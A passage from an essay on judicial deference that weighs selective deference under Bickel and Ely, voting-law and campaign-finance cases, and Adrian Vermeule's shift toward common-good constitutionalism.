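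This last charge seriously weakens the claim that uncertainty requires American courts to withdraw. It is a much weaker objection to a judge who wants to defer where courts already do, as on ordinary economic regulation, and to review laws on speech and race more closely. Caution about change therefore favors keeping a mixture of deference and review, which is roughly what some of Thayer's more moderate followers wanted.

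### Deferring only in some cases

Selective deference avoids several of these charges. It keeps *Brown*, requires no great upheaval in the United States, and allows for legislatures being less trustworthy on some subjects than on others. Sunstein says it would need certain judgements about institutions, the most important of which is that judges can tell when to stop deferring.

Bickel gave them little help with this. He praised what he called the "passive virtues", the ways a court can avoid ruling, such as declining to hear a case. The Court then neither strikes a law down nor approves it. In 1955, a year after *Brown*, it avoided deciding whether Virginia could ban interracial marriage, and it struck down such bans only in 1967. Choosing the right moment for a ruling takes political foresight, and outsiders can't easily check whether a judge has used it well. This approach requires unreliable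 judges to rely on their own judgement in the cases where the most is at stake.

Ely's approach is more definite. A passage quoted by the American Constitution Society (2026) reserves aggressive review for situations "where representative government cannot be trusted". A judge can often recognise such situations without first deciding whether the statute is valid. She can see that a law changes who may vote, how officials count votes or where district boundaries lie, and that the legislators who passed it have an interest in the result.

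In the example of 1,000 statutes, compared with the clear-mistake rule, full review caught another 40 percent of the invalid statutes but wrongly struck down another 18 percent of the valid ones. If the two errors are equally bad, full review is the better rule only for a class of statutes of which at least 31 percent are invalid. If wrongly upholding a statute is twice as bad as wrongly striking one down, the threshold falls to 18 percent. Before she reviews voting laws, the judge has to know that they are invalid unusually often, but not which ones are invalid.

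Nobody has measured that share, for the same reason that nobody has measured the Court's accuracy. But legislators want to keep their seats, which is a good reason to expect the share to be higher for voting laws than for milk regulations. Applying the principle of insufficient reason means ignoring this kind of weak but real evidence.

Placing a law in the exceptional class does not decide the case. In *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's requirement that voters show photo identification, although the record contained no evidence that anyone had ever impersonated a voter at the polls there. The justices knew the law concerned voting, but they disagreed about how much evidence the state needed and how heavy a burden the law imposed.

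Campaign spending is harder, because each side can claim to be protecting the political process. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a five-to-four majority struck down limits on independent political spending by corporations and unions. Two judges who accept Ely's principle can disagree about whether to defer to such limits. One may want to review them closely for fear that incumbents will silence their critics. The other may want to defer because the limits seem to repair the process by keeping rich donors from drowning out other voters.

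The exception can also grow. According to the American Constitution Society, David Sloss's *People v. The Court* (2025) builds on Ely's insight to argue that a future progressive Court should enforce the people's "affirmative, collective right to maintain effective control over our government". A right that broad could reach campaign finance, how districts are drawn and much else, so it would give judges far more discretion than a rule about who may cast a ballot.

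Ely's other concern, laws that burden minorities unable to protect themselves in politics, requires still more judgement. A court has to decide which groups qualify and whether a law reflects prejudice or a legitimate purpose, and it may share the prejudice. Judges who doubt their moral reliability have most reason to doubt it when a law never mentions race but falls mainly on one race, because such laws are harder to spot than racial classifications written into a statute.

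Selective deference is therefore most defensible when the exception depends on visible features of a law, such as a change in the right to vote. The more the exception requires judges to assess motives or the general health of democracy, the more it restores the discretion that deference was meant to limit.

### Vermeule's later view

Vermeule has since defended public authority on different grounds. *Law's Abnegation* (2016) argues that American courts have gradually given up much of their authority to the executive, and that they had good legal reasons to do so. Its title plays on Dworkin's *Law's Empire*. Balkinization's *On Adrian Vermeule's Law's Abnegation* (2017) explains that Dworkin gave courts a central role as forums of principle, whereas Vermeule describes a state in which agencies make most public policy. But Vermeule borrows Dworkin's method. According to a critical review from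 the Federalist Society, he defends deference as the view that both fits past legal practice and justifies it morally.

*Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022) takes this method further. As Leiter (2023) describes it, judges look for principles that fit earlier official decisions and, where these leave a gap, rely on whatever best justifies them morally. Dworkin's principles were broadly liberal, while Vermeule takes his from the natural law tradition and its idea of the common good.

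This is a large departure from the earlier argument. In 2006, Vermeule wanted judges to choose a method without settling deep disputes about law and morality, because people who disagreed about them could still agree that research takes a lot of time and effort. The later book's argument works only if one side of such a dispute is right. According to Balkinization's *The Other 630,000 Words* (2022), the book's constitutional theory rests on a view about the nature of law itself, so a reader who rejects that view has little reason to accept the rest. Even sympathetic readers such as Pojanowski and Walsh, in *Recovering Classical Legal Constitutionalism*, criticise the book from within the natural law tradition.

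He has kept more of his willingness to defer. In the book, he argues that general principles often leave legislators and officials to choose the details, and that judges should respect those choices within reasonable limits. Under the clear-text rule, a judge left equal protection to the legislature because she could not trust herself to apply it, whereas under the later view she leaves many decisions to public officials because making them is part of their proper work. She may also look beyond the text to moral principle, so the later view does not require courts to stop enforcing most of the Bill of Rights, though some of its guarantees might come to mean something quite different.

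One could hold both positions. Ius & Iustitium's *Two Versions of Textualism* explains that close adherence to text can rest on moral goods such as certainty and predictability, and on the claim that a certain class of decision-makers will best secure those goods by keeping to the text. It doesn't require the belief that only text is law. A judge could therefore believe that law exists to serve the common good and conclude that she will serve it best by enforcing only clear provisions. Sunstein's second-order perfectionist reasons in the same way from a different moral theory.

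But someone who combines the two positions still has to compare institutions. In a passage quoted by Front Porch Republic, Vermeule says his theory chiefly aims to give rulers the power to govern well and to oblige them to do so. That duty provides a standard for judging rulers but no evidence that they meet it. As Balkinization's review notes, Vermeule's book also describes the common good only in part, which makes it hard for a judge to say when an official's choice exceeds reasonable limits.
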